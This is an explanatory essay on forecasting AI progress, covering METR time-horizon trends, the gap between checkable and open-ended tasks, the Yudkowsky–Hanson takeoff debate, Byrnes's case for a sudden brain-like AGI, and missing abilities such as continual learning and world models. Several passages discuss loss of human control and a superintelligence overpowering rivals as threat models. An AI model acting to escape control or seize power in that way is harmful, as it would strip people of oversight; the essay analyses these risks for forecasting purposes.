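Forecasters have misjudged the speed of AI progress in both directions. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found nearly all of them too slow. Those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among the slowest, while those of AI company heads were slightly too fast. *AI 2027* was also too fast at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised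 to 75%. Estimates from November 2026 then implied that AI was already speeding up progress at the developer Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive of the group's model forecasts, made less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by then was under 4%.

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, Cotra already felt that was much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours comes from a different set of tasks, but it suggests that the January forecast was about right and that Cotra overcorrected in March.

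Forecasters' record of underestimating AI progress is a reason to take forecasts of fast progress seriously. It is weaker evidence that no further breakthrough is needed, because the forecasts they got wrong mostly concern abilities that people already know how to test, and models could exceed all of those forecasts and still lack something essential.

### Models that stop learning

One candidate for that missing ability is continual learning. Without it, a model can't get better at a job over months as an employee does. In the comments on Alexander's essay, one Astral Codex Ten reader thought the obstacle was mostly commercial, because developers replace their models every few months and a company that let its own copy learn on the job would have to start again with each new version. On this view, developers could add the ability if scaling faltered. Another reader cited the AI researcher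 Steven Byrnes for the opposite claim, that a model built by imitating human text cannot become a true continual learner through later training and would have to learn that way from the beginning.

Neither reader had experimental evidence. A third possibility is that frequent retraining does most of what continual learning would do. Developers can train a new model every few months to correct the mistakes of earlier ones, provided they collect the right examples. Retraining would be a poor substitute for continual learning in a job where the important lessons are private and specific to one workplace.

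### The chasm between checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise an objection that is harder to answer in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, because they accept the trends but question what those trends measure. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning helps explain why such a gap would exist, because it needs a reward. A computer can work out a reward in seconds by running a program's tests or checking a proof, but judging whether a new direction of research was a good choice takes longer.

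Several results fit this account. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the tests useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Inside OpenAI, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). A success rate near one half puts their horizon in that range, and METR's figure of 27 hours is around ten times as long.

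In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam finds a much larger gap at a stricter standard. Naam compared benchmark trends for September 2026 with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, counting only tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The trends implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the real horizon at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes). The comparison has weak points, some of which Naam discusses. Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizon from a general index of AI ability, some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible, and Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

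Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If AI's horizon in real work is always 133 times shorter than its horizon on benchmarks, the gap is about seven doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the real horizon would reach any given length only about two years after the benchmark horizon did. A constant gap therefore delays the forecast without changing the growth rate. If the gap keeps widening, the benchmark trend can't be used to forecast real work. Naam thinks it is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. That evidence covers only four months at one company. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which suggests that benchmark progress carries over to some extent.

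Reaching superintelligence requires choosing research directions, and automatic rewards are hardest to write for that kind of work. Present methods may be enough if skill at problems whose answers can be checked automatically brings good judgement with it. If it doesn't, learning to make such judgements is a missing breakthrough, and the trends in this section would show little sign that it is missing.

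### A visible trend with no obvious alarm

If present methods do suffice, outsiders can see the danger approaching and roughly estimate when it will arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that people would lose control of AI systems with a time horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. Today's horizon of 27 hours would reach that after a little over six doublings, or 22 months. An error of 10% in the doubling time would move the date by about two months, and an error of a factor of 2.3 in today's horizon would move it by about four. Few dangers can be forecast that precisely, but the forecast depends on the benchmark measuring the right thing.

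The same steady trend leaves little time at the end. With tenfold growth a year, AI would have a horizon of about 200 hours, or five working weeks, one year before the threshold. A government that waited until AI was halfway to the threshold would have 3.6 months left. The curve would not show when to act, since each new model would improve on the last by about the usual amount. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues looked at the trends and called for an urgent pause or slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI. Eleven days later Naam argued that the charts behind such forecasts were wrong. A warning period begins with a widely recognised sign, and people may never recognise a steady rise in the horizon as one.

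Some of the evidence is also private. METR's published horizons cover public models, while developers may be using stronger ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

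A flattening curve might not mean that the danger had passed. Alexander expects that if scaling stopped working, developers would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, find one that worked, and continue from where they had stopped. Those months would look like the end of the trend to everyone outside the companies.

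## The view that one decisive breakthrough is missing

People who think one decisive breakthrough is missing expect it to do much more than restart a stalled trend, which is the role Alexander imagines for it. They think nobody yet knows how to build a machine that figures things out as people do, and that current methods make up for this at enormous expense. Whoever works out how could then go from an unremarkable system to superintelligence very quickly.

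### Deep insights into the design of minds

Yudkowsky argued for a version of this view in a late 2008 online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", meaning that within weeks or hours one AI would become far smarter than anything else. Hanson thought that powerful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones.

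In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky explained why a few insights might matter so much. He defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Evolution seldom finds anything so general. In Yudkowsky's parable, some creatures evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, but never addition in general, because the special cases cover almost everything they need. A person who understands addition can do any sum. If intelligence also rests on general principles, programmers who discovered them could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else.

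He also thought the necessary computers already existed. In *Hard Takeoff* he noted that a brain cell fires at most about 100 times a second, while a 2008 processor ran two billion steps a second. He argued that hardware was so far ahead of the theory of thinking that getting the theory right could cause a sudden jump in AI capability.

AI's progress since then has depended on computing power much more than Yudkowsky expected. Partly for that reason, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay that scores the predictions made in the debate, gives Hanson a slight lead. One reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that researchers in 2008 might eventually have invented today's methods if given today's chips, but would have got a long way quickly with their own chips if given today's papers. In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that OpenAI's GPT-3 was some evidence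 for the rival view. But he still did not believe that the same design, made about 1,700 times larger and trained on far more data, would match a person.

Yudkowsky no longer bases the case on insight alone. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, present the current version in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds, where a little more of the same thing produces a very different result. An AI might cross one when its developers fix its long-term memory, or when it becomes able to build a smarter AI. They write that the missing piece could be any of a dozen things, and that it might take a new design and ten years of research or just a model three or four times larger. This claim is weaker than the one in 2008, since a larger model needs no breakthrough,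 and it is easier to defend.

A threshold leaves little warning only if nobody can calculate where it lies. A real example of Yudkowsky's pile of uranium is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. A chain reaction sustains itself once each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. In Fermi's reactor that average reached 1.0006, and the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes he let it run, growing about 16,000-fold. A bystander would have seen nothing special about the 57th layer, but Fermi had calculated beforehand that adding it would make the reaction self-sustaining. AI researchers have no theory that would let them make a similar calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows which changes made human brains so much more capable than those of other apes, so nobody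 can look at an AI and tell how close it is to a similar change.

### Byrnes's simple core

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, makes the most detailed recent case for a single missing breakthrough. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's language models lack, and that somebody will eventually discover it. The result would be a new paradigm, which he calls brain-like AGI.

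Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean something that can figure out what it doesn't know. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Groups of people do such things without help from a more intelligent species. He thinks language models will never pass this test, however much developers enlarge or refine them. He also thinks developers are making up for the missing core with vast amounts of computing power and engineering.

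His evidence that such a core exists is the human brain, especially the cortex, its folded outer layer. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks it is more or less a single learning method that starts out knowing nothing and learns vision, language, movement and reasoning. The instructions for building it have to fit into the human genome, which is fairly small. With this one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, although evolution hadn't prepared them for any of these. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Byrnes argues that if any of these theories were complete and correct, somebody could turn it into a program that does what a cortex does.

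The brain proves that some physical process can do all this, but that process may be too complex for one discovery to reveal, or may not be very different from what AI already does. One reader quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, as saying that AI models have already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex." The reader also noted that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. But the newer designs all learn from the same kind of data in much the same way, so they could share a limitation that a brain doesn't have.

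### Most of the climb happens out of sight

A new technology normally becomes useful long before it becomes overwhelming. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to be an exception, because it would not learn by imitating people.

Pretraining on human text quickly gives a language model a great deal of human ability, but Byrnes thinks imitation stops adding ability near the limit of what people already know. People don't learn from one another by simply copying. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she tries to work out what he meant rather than repeating it in similar situations. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them to copy even created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language.

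A machine that learned like this would have to start from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any player then takes little more, because it doesn't rely on human examples, which would run out.

Language models also keep the new method from attracting much money or attention while it does less than they do. Byrnes thinks it will be nearly finished by the time it can do something they can't. Shortly before then, he thinks, its status will probably be like that of probabilistic programming today, a specialised field that has some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but is ignored by most people in AI. If he is right, better language models shorten the warning, because they raise the level a rival must reach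 before anybody notices it. The models of late 2026 have raised that level a good deal since he wrote.

### A fast takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes estimates that once the new paradigm is clearly relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, in which language models cross the same gap after millions of person-years of research. The table shows how long each amount of work would take if a team could divide it perfectly.

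| Research still needed | Team of 15 | Team of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 person-years | 2 years | 11 days |
| 1 million person-years | about 67,000 years | 1,000 years |

Real teams can't divide work so neatly, and some experiments can't be hurried, but the table still shows why forecasters who expect language models to lead to superintelligence soon must also expect AI to do most of the research. In Bostrom's terms, they expect effort to rise sharply. Byrnes doesn't need that assumption because he expects difficulty to fall sharply instead. He agrees that AI might go on to improve itself, but thinks this would only shorten a period that was already short, because an AI that good at AI research would already be about as good at everything else.

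Training would not add much time. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4. That comes to about 2 × 10^22 operations. He expects developers to use more like ten Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, and to need a couple of weeks. Ten H100s at full speed would take a little over three weeks to do that many operations, which is roughly consistent with his estimate.

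Overall, Byrnes expects it to take two years at most to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. It could also take almost no time, because a single training run might pass both the point where the method is clearly relevant to AGI and the point where it is superintelligent, perhaps in the same week. A leading group that kept its method secret could go more slowly, but he thinks that would add months at best.

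He also doubts that anyone would release the system before it was superintelligent. Companies sell language models partly to pay for computers, but a project that needs only ten chips would not be under that pressure, and its engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world much like today's. The public would have had no early products to judge it by, and the developers might still be testing it.

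The low estimate for computing power is the least supported of these numbers. Byrnes does not defend it in the essay and says it rests largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky similarly suggested that consumer hardware from 2008 could run a human-level mind, and so far nobody has come close to doing so. One reader of Byrnes's essay argued that the brain's advantage lies in its enormous number of connections, and that graphics cards are much better at arithmetic than at moving data among that many connections. If so, a gaming card would be far too weak to run a human-level mind.

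### What human evolution can show

Byrnes, like Yudkowsky, argues from the gap in ability between people and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's, with no extra module for engineering. The most obvious difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger.

This is better evidence for thresholds than for a single missing idea. If size made the difference, humans crossed the threshold by scaling. But language models grew about a thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, if an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size is right, and no comparable leap followed. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky himself guessed that the human line went through a cascade rather than a single change. Better models of other people led to better models of oneself, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded cleverness even more. He wrote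 that our ancestors "fell up the stairs", with each step making the next more likely. That would look sudden in the fossil record, but someone watching an AI go through the same steps might see each of them.

Christiano makes a more basic objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, arguing that evolution did not select for the ability to produce technology. An ape that was slightly better at science had no more offspring as a result, so the ability could stay near zero for millions of years and then rise quickly once it began to help apes reproduce. AI developers, by contrast, reward every small gain in useful ability as soon as they see it. If evolution had selected apes for engineering all along, the path from chimpanzee to human might have looked gradual.

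Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this in *Hard Takeoff*. One of his candidates for the decisive change was motivation, since more curious apes would use their existing brainpower in new ways. In that case, he wrote, he would expect no such jump in AI, but would expect AI to be effective at an earlier stage than the human example suggests.

Culture weakens the comparison further. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, and for most of that time people had neither farms nor writing. Their power grew as they passed on what they had learned. In *New report*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated it as an open question how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual people being cleverer, and how much from a one-time gain when our ancestors became able to accumulate knowledge. If accumulated knowledge explains most of the gap, AI has already had much of the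 benefit, because it learned from human writing from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, for this reason, language and science may not act as thresholds for AI.

Byrnes answers that somebody had to create the culture. People began with no textbooks and invented everything in them, and he thinks language models could not do the same. This is a fair reply, and AI might lack that ability. But the ability worked slowly in people. Thousands of years passed between the first farms and the first computers, with the same brain design throughout. A machine with the same ability would think faster and could begin with everything people have written, so it need not take nearly as long. That extra speed would come from its hardware and from existing writing, however, and the human example gives little evidence of how much either would help.

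### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection to this view is that a much better kind of AI would be worth a fortune, so if it were possible, somebody would probably have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that commercially valuable inventions seldom appear suddenly, many years after they become possible. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and the torpedo bat, a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. He also mentions the statistics of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

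Most of these examples come from fields where few people were looking. Discussing AlphaGo with Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano said that DeepMind could make so much progress because hardly anyone had invested in playing Go better. AI as a whole now attracts more investment than almost any other technology. Byrnes could answer that nearly all the money goes to language models, which leaves the alternative about as neglected as Go once was. But he also writes that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to find out how the cortex works. The more they have spent, the harder the problem must be, and the less reason there is to expect a solution soon.

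Byrnes thinks the new paradigm will probably arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025, but stresses that nobody knows. One reader saw no good reason to expect it within ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's method yet. A second reader replied that experiments on the scale of a brain have only recently become affordable. Training with as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the second reader expected that to fall to about $30,000 in 2030. Even so, this reader gave AGI only about a 20% chance within ten years if progress in language models fizzled out.

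Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show that a problem can resist everyone for a long time and still have a simple answer. Nobody had proved it, despite a million-dollar prize. He considered the objection that companies would surely have solved it if they had spent billions on it, and answered that this was possible but not certain.

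In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). This strengthens part of the analogy, because the problem stayed open for 167 years despite the fame and money on offer, and was then solved all at once. The first proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Five days later it was followed by a version of 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The first solution to a hard problem can evidently be far longer than it needs to be, although even the shorter proof lacks the elegance Byrnes had in mind.

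In other respects the proof counts against Byrnes. It came from a company that had spent billions on AI, as his imaginary objector would have predicted, and a language model did much of the work. Byrnes had given two replies to the objection that AI will discover the next paradigm before people do. He expected language models to remain helpful tools, like search engines or programming libraries, and he did not much care who made the discovery, because the danger would come afterwards. The first reply is now hard to defend, at least in mathematics. The second still holds, but if AI can help find ideas that people had missed for a century, the new paradigm could arrive sooner than Byrnes assumed. However, a computer can check each step of a proof, which it cannot do for a theory of intelligence.

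### What would slow it down

Byrnes's scenario depends on the last stretch of research being easy. In the discussion below his essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that this stretch would be slow. Like the commenter who answered Tyre, he expects the first version to be weak, and he thinks developers may combine it with language models. The new paradigm would then join the existing trend instead of replacing it overnight. Greenblatt also expects somebody to use a large data centre to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, and he expects this to happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

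Greenblatt also denied that a method with a simple core must be quick to find. The main ideas behind today's language models would fit into a 30-page guide, yet researchers took many years to get from the first of them to the present models. He also did not accept that the new method must do without imitation. Developers could also train a brain-like system on a great deal of human text, and would want to, because that would make it useful sooner.

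Byrnes doubted that this would help. He argued that Alice would probably understand less if a module in her brain made her repeat whatever Bob said. And if the mixture did no better than language models, that would not count against his estimate, which covers only the period after the new method does something impressive that language models can't do. Greenblatt replied that people do learn a lot by imitating others, whatever one calls it, and that they might learn more if they could read as much as a language model does.

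They also disagreed about the board games that Byrnes uses as a comparison. Greenblatt pointed out that chess and Go programs took many years to get from ordinary human play to champion level. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play. For AI in general, he expects slower gains near the level of the best people, with each tenfold increase in computing power adding about 1.2 standard deviations of human skill. He defines "strongly superhuman" as three standard deviations above the best person, so reaching it from that person's level would take about 300 times more computing power.

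How long that takes depends on how much computation the first good version needs. Greenblatt thinks it might use 1,000 times as much as a human lifetime to match top experts, or about 3 × 10^26 operations. He expected the largest training runs in 2025 to be only about three times bigger. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues use for hardware and spending, developers would need more than three further years to reach 300 times as much, unless better algorithms shortened the wait. Byrnes estimates that a human-level system would need 2 × 10^22 operations, in which case the same developers would start with 50,000 times as much computation as they needed. Byrnes expects a fast takeoff largely because he believes the first version will need so little computation.

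Another participant returned to evolution, arguing that the brain's method is probably a collection of separate innovations because each evolutionary step had to be useful in itself. If there are twenty of them, researchers might reach a modest AGI with the first few and then spend years on the rest. Somebody else replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but a person who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Researchers who copy the brain might likewise have nothing that works until the end, while those who work out its principles for themselves would progress more gradually, as the original engineers did.

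Byrnes replied by asking what would hold progress back. A gradual takeoff needs an obstacle that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He expects that once people understand the brain in outline, they will find any missing details in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. In a July 2026 note, he added that any long series of improvements in language models came from features that brain-like AGI would not share. Greenblatt answers that inefficiency would be the obstacle, since a first version that wastes most of its computing power could be useful for years before it became cheap to run. Byrnes's failure to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that there is none, because people who build a new technology often discover its limits only when they run into them.

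Byrnes also considers that he may be wrong about the speed, and that mediocre AGIs might spread around the world for five years before anything better appears. He argues that this would not prevent the final leap, because a later superintelligence could still overpower or outbid all of them. He adds that more stages would not help either, since at least one would still be large enough to give its owner overwhelming power. He may be right, but the five years would provide much more warning, because governments and the public would have seen AGI at work and would have years to act before the leap.

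### Whether language models get there first

All of this matters only if language models don't reach superintelligence by themselves. Byrnes says they won't, "not soon, not ever", but he doesn't argue for this claim in the essay and expects events to settle the question soon.

In an interview in early 2026, he still expected a new paradigm to go from almost unknown to superintelligence in two years or less. He had stopped saying that language models would plateau, because they plainly keep improving, as chess programs do. He now says instead that they will never match a brain in certain respects. He admitted that, if forced to guess, he would have predicted that language models would be less capable than they already were.

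He now thinks they mainly lack continual learning. A model can hold a new idea in its working memory for the length of a task, but it can't spend months building further ideas on top of it. He imagines millions of language models spending thousands of years in a sealed box, with a virtual world to explore but no new data from people, and doubts that they would build up new knowledge as humanity did. For the same reason, he thinks models are much better at work that takes a person minutes or perhaps hours than at work that takes weeks or months.

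That last claim will soon be tested. METR's longest time horizon in November 2026 is 27 hours, or more than three working days. At the recent rate of growth, it would be nearly seven working weeks a year later. Success at METR's software tasks would not completely refute Byrnes because, as he points out, AI companies spend heavily on specialised training data for programming. A language model that founded and ran a billion-dollar company by itself would refute him by his own standard. His case would look much better if models kept improving at work with checkable answers but made little progress at building new fields of knowledge. The research to watch would then be in small laboratories and little-read papers.

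## The view that several distinct breakthroughs are missing

Many researchers agree with Byrnes that language models lack something essential, but they don't expect a single discovery to supply it. They name separate missing abilities, such as learning on the job or planning years ahead, and think more than one may need a new idea. The best-known lists come from Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun.

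### Russell's list and what became of it

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, named four missing abilities in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The first was language understanding and the common sense it requires. The second was cumulative learning, which means using existing knowledge to learn more. His example was the detection of gravitational waves in 2015, which depended on centuries of earlier physics. Third, AI had to discover actions for itself, so that it could plan in large steps such as "book a flight" instead of individual finger movements. Fourth, it had to manage its own thinking by deciding which questions deserved more thought.

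AI has since achieved one of the four and parts of two others. Three years after the book, *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) still called machines' grasp of language "brittle and often parrot-like". That description doesn't fit models that can do a day's programming from written instructions. Reasoning models manage their own thinking to some extent, since they can spend longer on a hard problem than on an easy one. They must also invent intermediate steps to finish long software tasks, although this is weaker evidence that they could do so in unfamiliar work. Cumulative learning is still mostly missing, because a model doesn't keep what it discovers after its training ends.

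Russell was better at naming the gaps than at predicting what would fill them. In 2022 he thought that AI would probably move back, within a decade, from large neural networks towards systems built on logic and probability. So far, most of the progress on the gaps he listed has come from larger networks and more reinforcement learning.

Nobody can name the day machines began to understand language. If the remaining breakthroughs arrive the same way, they won't be clear public milestones, because people will argue about whether each one has happened until the question no longer seems worth debating.

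### The lists of Hassabis and LeCun

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins with AlphaFold, said in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). His candidates were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of working memory, and long-term reasoning and planning. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses two further gaps. Models are inconsistent, so one that solves olympiad problems may fail at elementary maths when the question is reworded. They also lack the creativity to pose an important new problem.

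That makes more gaps than breakthroughs, so either one idea must close several gaps or existing methods must close some. Hassabis takes the second possibility seriously. In Y Combinator's April interview *Demis Hassabis*, he said that at most one or two big ideas were missing and put the odds that any were missing at about 50-50.

His count concerns AGI, which he defines unusually strictly as a system with every cognitive ability that any human brain has shown, including Einstein's and Mozart's, as well as physical skill. When Kantrowitz suggested that many people would call this superintelligence, Hassabis disagreed, because individual people have done these things. He reserves that word for abilities no brain has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. One test he proposes for AGI is to train a model only on material from before 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein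 completed in 1915. Kanchwala calls this the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 wouldn't meet Hassabis's standard, since he asks for a system that could have thought of the hypothesis itself.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is more pessimistic about the present paradigm. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards language models as a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. A world model is an internal model of how things behave, which a system can use to predict the results of its actions. Hassabis also wants world models, but he is sure that large models like today's will be a key part of AGI. He considers it an open question whether they will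 be the only part.

| Ability | Russell (2019 and 2022) | Hassabis (2026) | LeCun (2026) | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | Missing | Not on his list | The easy part | Largely achieved |
| Learning that builds up over time | Missing | Missing | Not his main concern | Workarounds only |
| Lasting, selective memory | Not listed separately | Missing | Not his main concern | Workarounds only |
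| Planning over long periods | Missing | Missing | Needs a world model | About a day of work in software |
| Predicting the physical world | Not listed separately | Needed for long plans | The central gap | Convincing video, limited robots |
| Managing one's own thinking | Missing | Not listed separately | Not his main concern | Partly achieved |
| Consistency and original ideas | Not listed separately | Missing | Not his main concern | Disputed |

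The lists agree most on long-range planning. Their differences partly reflect what each man wants to build. Hassabis wants to build an AI scientist, so he is concerned with AI's ability to produce original ideas, while LeCun wants machines that can act in the physical world.

### Learning and remembering

Continual learning is hard for neural networks because they store many facts in the same parameters, which help with thousands of different tasks. When a developer adjusts those parameters to teach a model something new, the change can damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers described as early as 1989. Developers avoid it by mixing old and new material in a large training run and then keeping the parameters fixed.

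Brains are better than current AI models at continuing to learn. Hassabis, who studied memory for his doctorate, points to sleep, when the brain replays important experiences and works them into what it already knows. DeepMind borrowed this idea in 2013 for a program that learned Atari games partly by replaying its own past games. It worked because a game is a limited environment with a clear score. He isn't sure that such techniques will extend to the real world, and in January 2026 he said that nobody had yet solved how to let a model change as it is used. He described Google's newly released Personal Intelligence, which draws on a user's own data, as "baby steps" towards this.

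A network that keeps learning can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this by training a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one version, it got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a far simpler model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the least useful units so that the network always has fresh ones to learn with.

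Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, has since started Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The picture experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. It showed how a network can keep learning new tasks, which is a different problem from remembering old ones, and it used networks far smaller than today's language models. Oak Lab's goal is a model with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

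The usual substitute for lasting memory is a long context window, the stretch of text, sound or images that a model can process at once. Some windows now hold a million tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides its input. That is enough for a long document but, according to Hassabis, for only about 20 minutes of video. At that rate, a month of a person's waking life would fill about 1.4 billion tokens. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so a window 1,400 times longer needs about two million times as many comparisons. Genewein and colleagues mention newer designs, such as Mamba, in which computation grows only in proportion to the length.

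A context window that took less computation wouldn't solve the whole problem. Hassabis points out that a model must still find the memory relevant to its current decision, and that present systems store trivial and false information along with the rest. People forget most of what happens to them and hold only about seven items in working memory, yet they usually remember what they need. Hassabis agreed when his interviewer at Y Combinator called the current workarounds "duct tape".

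Whether AI lacks continual learning depends on the definition. Genewein and colleagues note that some people use the term for any process in which AI saves its results and draws on them later, including notes, software tools and proofs. AI already learns in that sense. The stricter sense requires the model itself to become more skilled, and no widely used language model does this while in use.

### Predicting the world and planning in it

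LeCun's argument for world models starts from the fact that language models learn to predict the next word. He accepts that this works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but says most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report on a talk he gave in Seoul in October, he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The teenager has also spent some seventeen years watching how things move, which supports LeCun's conclusion because it suggests that the car lacks general knowledge of the world rather than driving practice.

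LeCun's proposed method leaves out details that nobody could predict. A system that tries to predict every pixel of a street scene wastes computation on the movement of leaves. His systems reduce the scene to a compact summary and predict how the summary will change, so they can learn that a car is about to turn without predicting how each leaf will move.

Meta tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model that LeCun helped develop. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It then controlled arms in laboratories that it had no data from. Given a picture of the goal, it predicted the results of candidate movements and chose the one whose result was closest to the picture. It could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. This is real planning with a learned world model, but only over seconds and on a tabletop.

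Hassabis sees early world models in video generators such as Google's Veo, which have learned some "intuitive physics" from videos. He admits that the results look right but aren't accurate enough for a physicist. Such errors matter for planning because they accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it has a 37% chance of getting through a 100-step plan and almost no chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Language models can work for hours on software partly because they run the program, see what failed and try again. This is harder when a mistake takes years to show up, as it can when someone chooses the wrong degree.

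Hassabis's example of a long plan was roughly a four-year degree taken to get a better job ten years from now. Reinforcement learning is badly suited to such plans because the reward comes only once, at the end, and nobody can run the decade a million times to see which choices helped. With an accurate world model, a system could practise on simulated experience instead. Genewein and colleagues cite DeepMind research from 2020 that did this in games and simulated tasks, and they consider robust world models a prerequisite for human-level AGI. If they are right, the progress from an hour of work to a day may not extend to plans that take years.

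### Why paradigm shifts are so hard to forecast

Genewein and colleagues classify work on most of these gaps as "evolutions" of the present paradigm. Outsiders can follow that work through papers and products and roughly estimate when it will succeed.

They consider true paradigm shifts "near impossible" to predict, in both timing and effects. A shift would probably be a response to the present paradigm reaching its ceiling, and nobody knows where that ceiling is. The possibilities they mention have little in common. Developers might move to chips that imitate the electrical spikes of nerve cells, train models by reinforcement learning from the start instead of on text, or find a design that avoids some mathematical limit of present networks. The gain might be far lower electricity costs or an ability nobody has anticipated.

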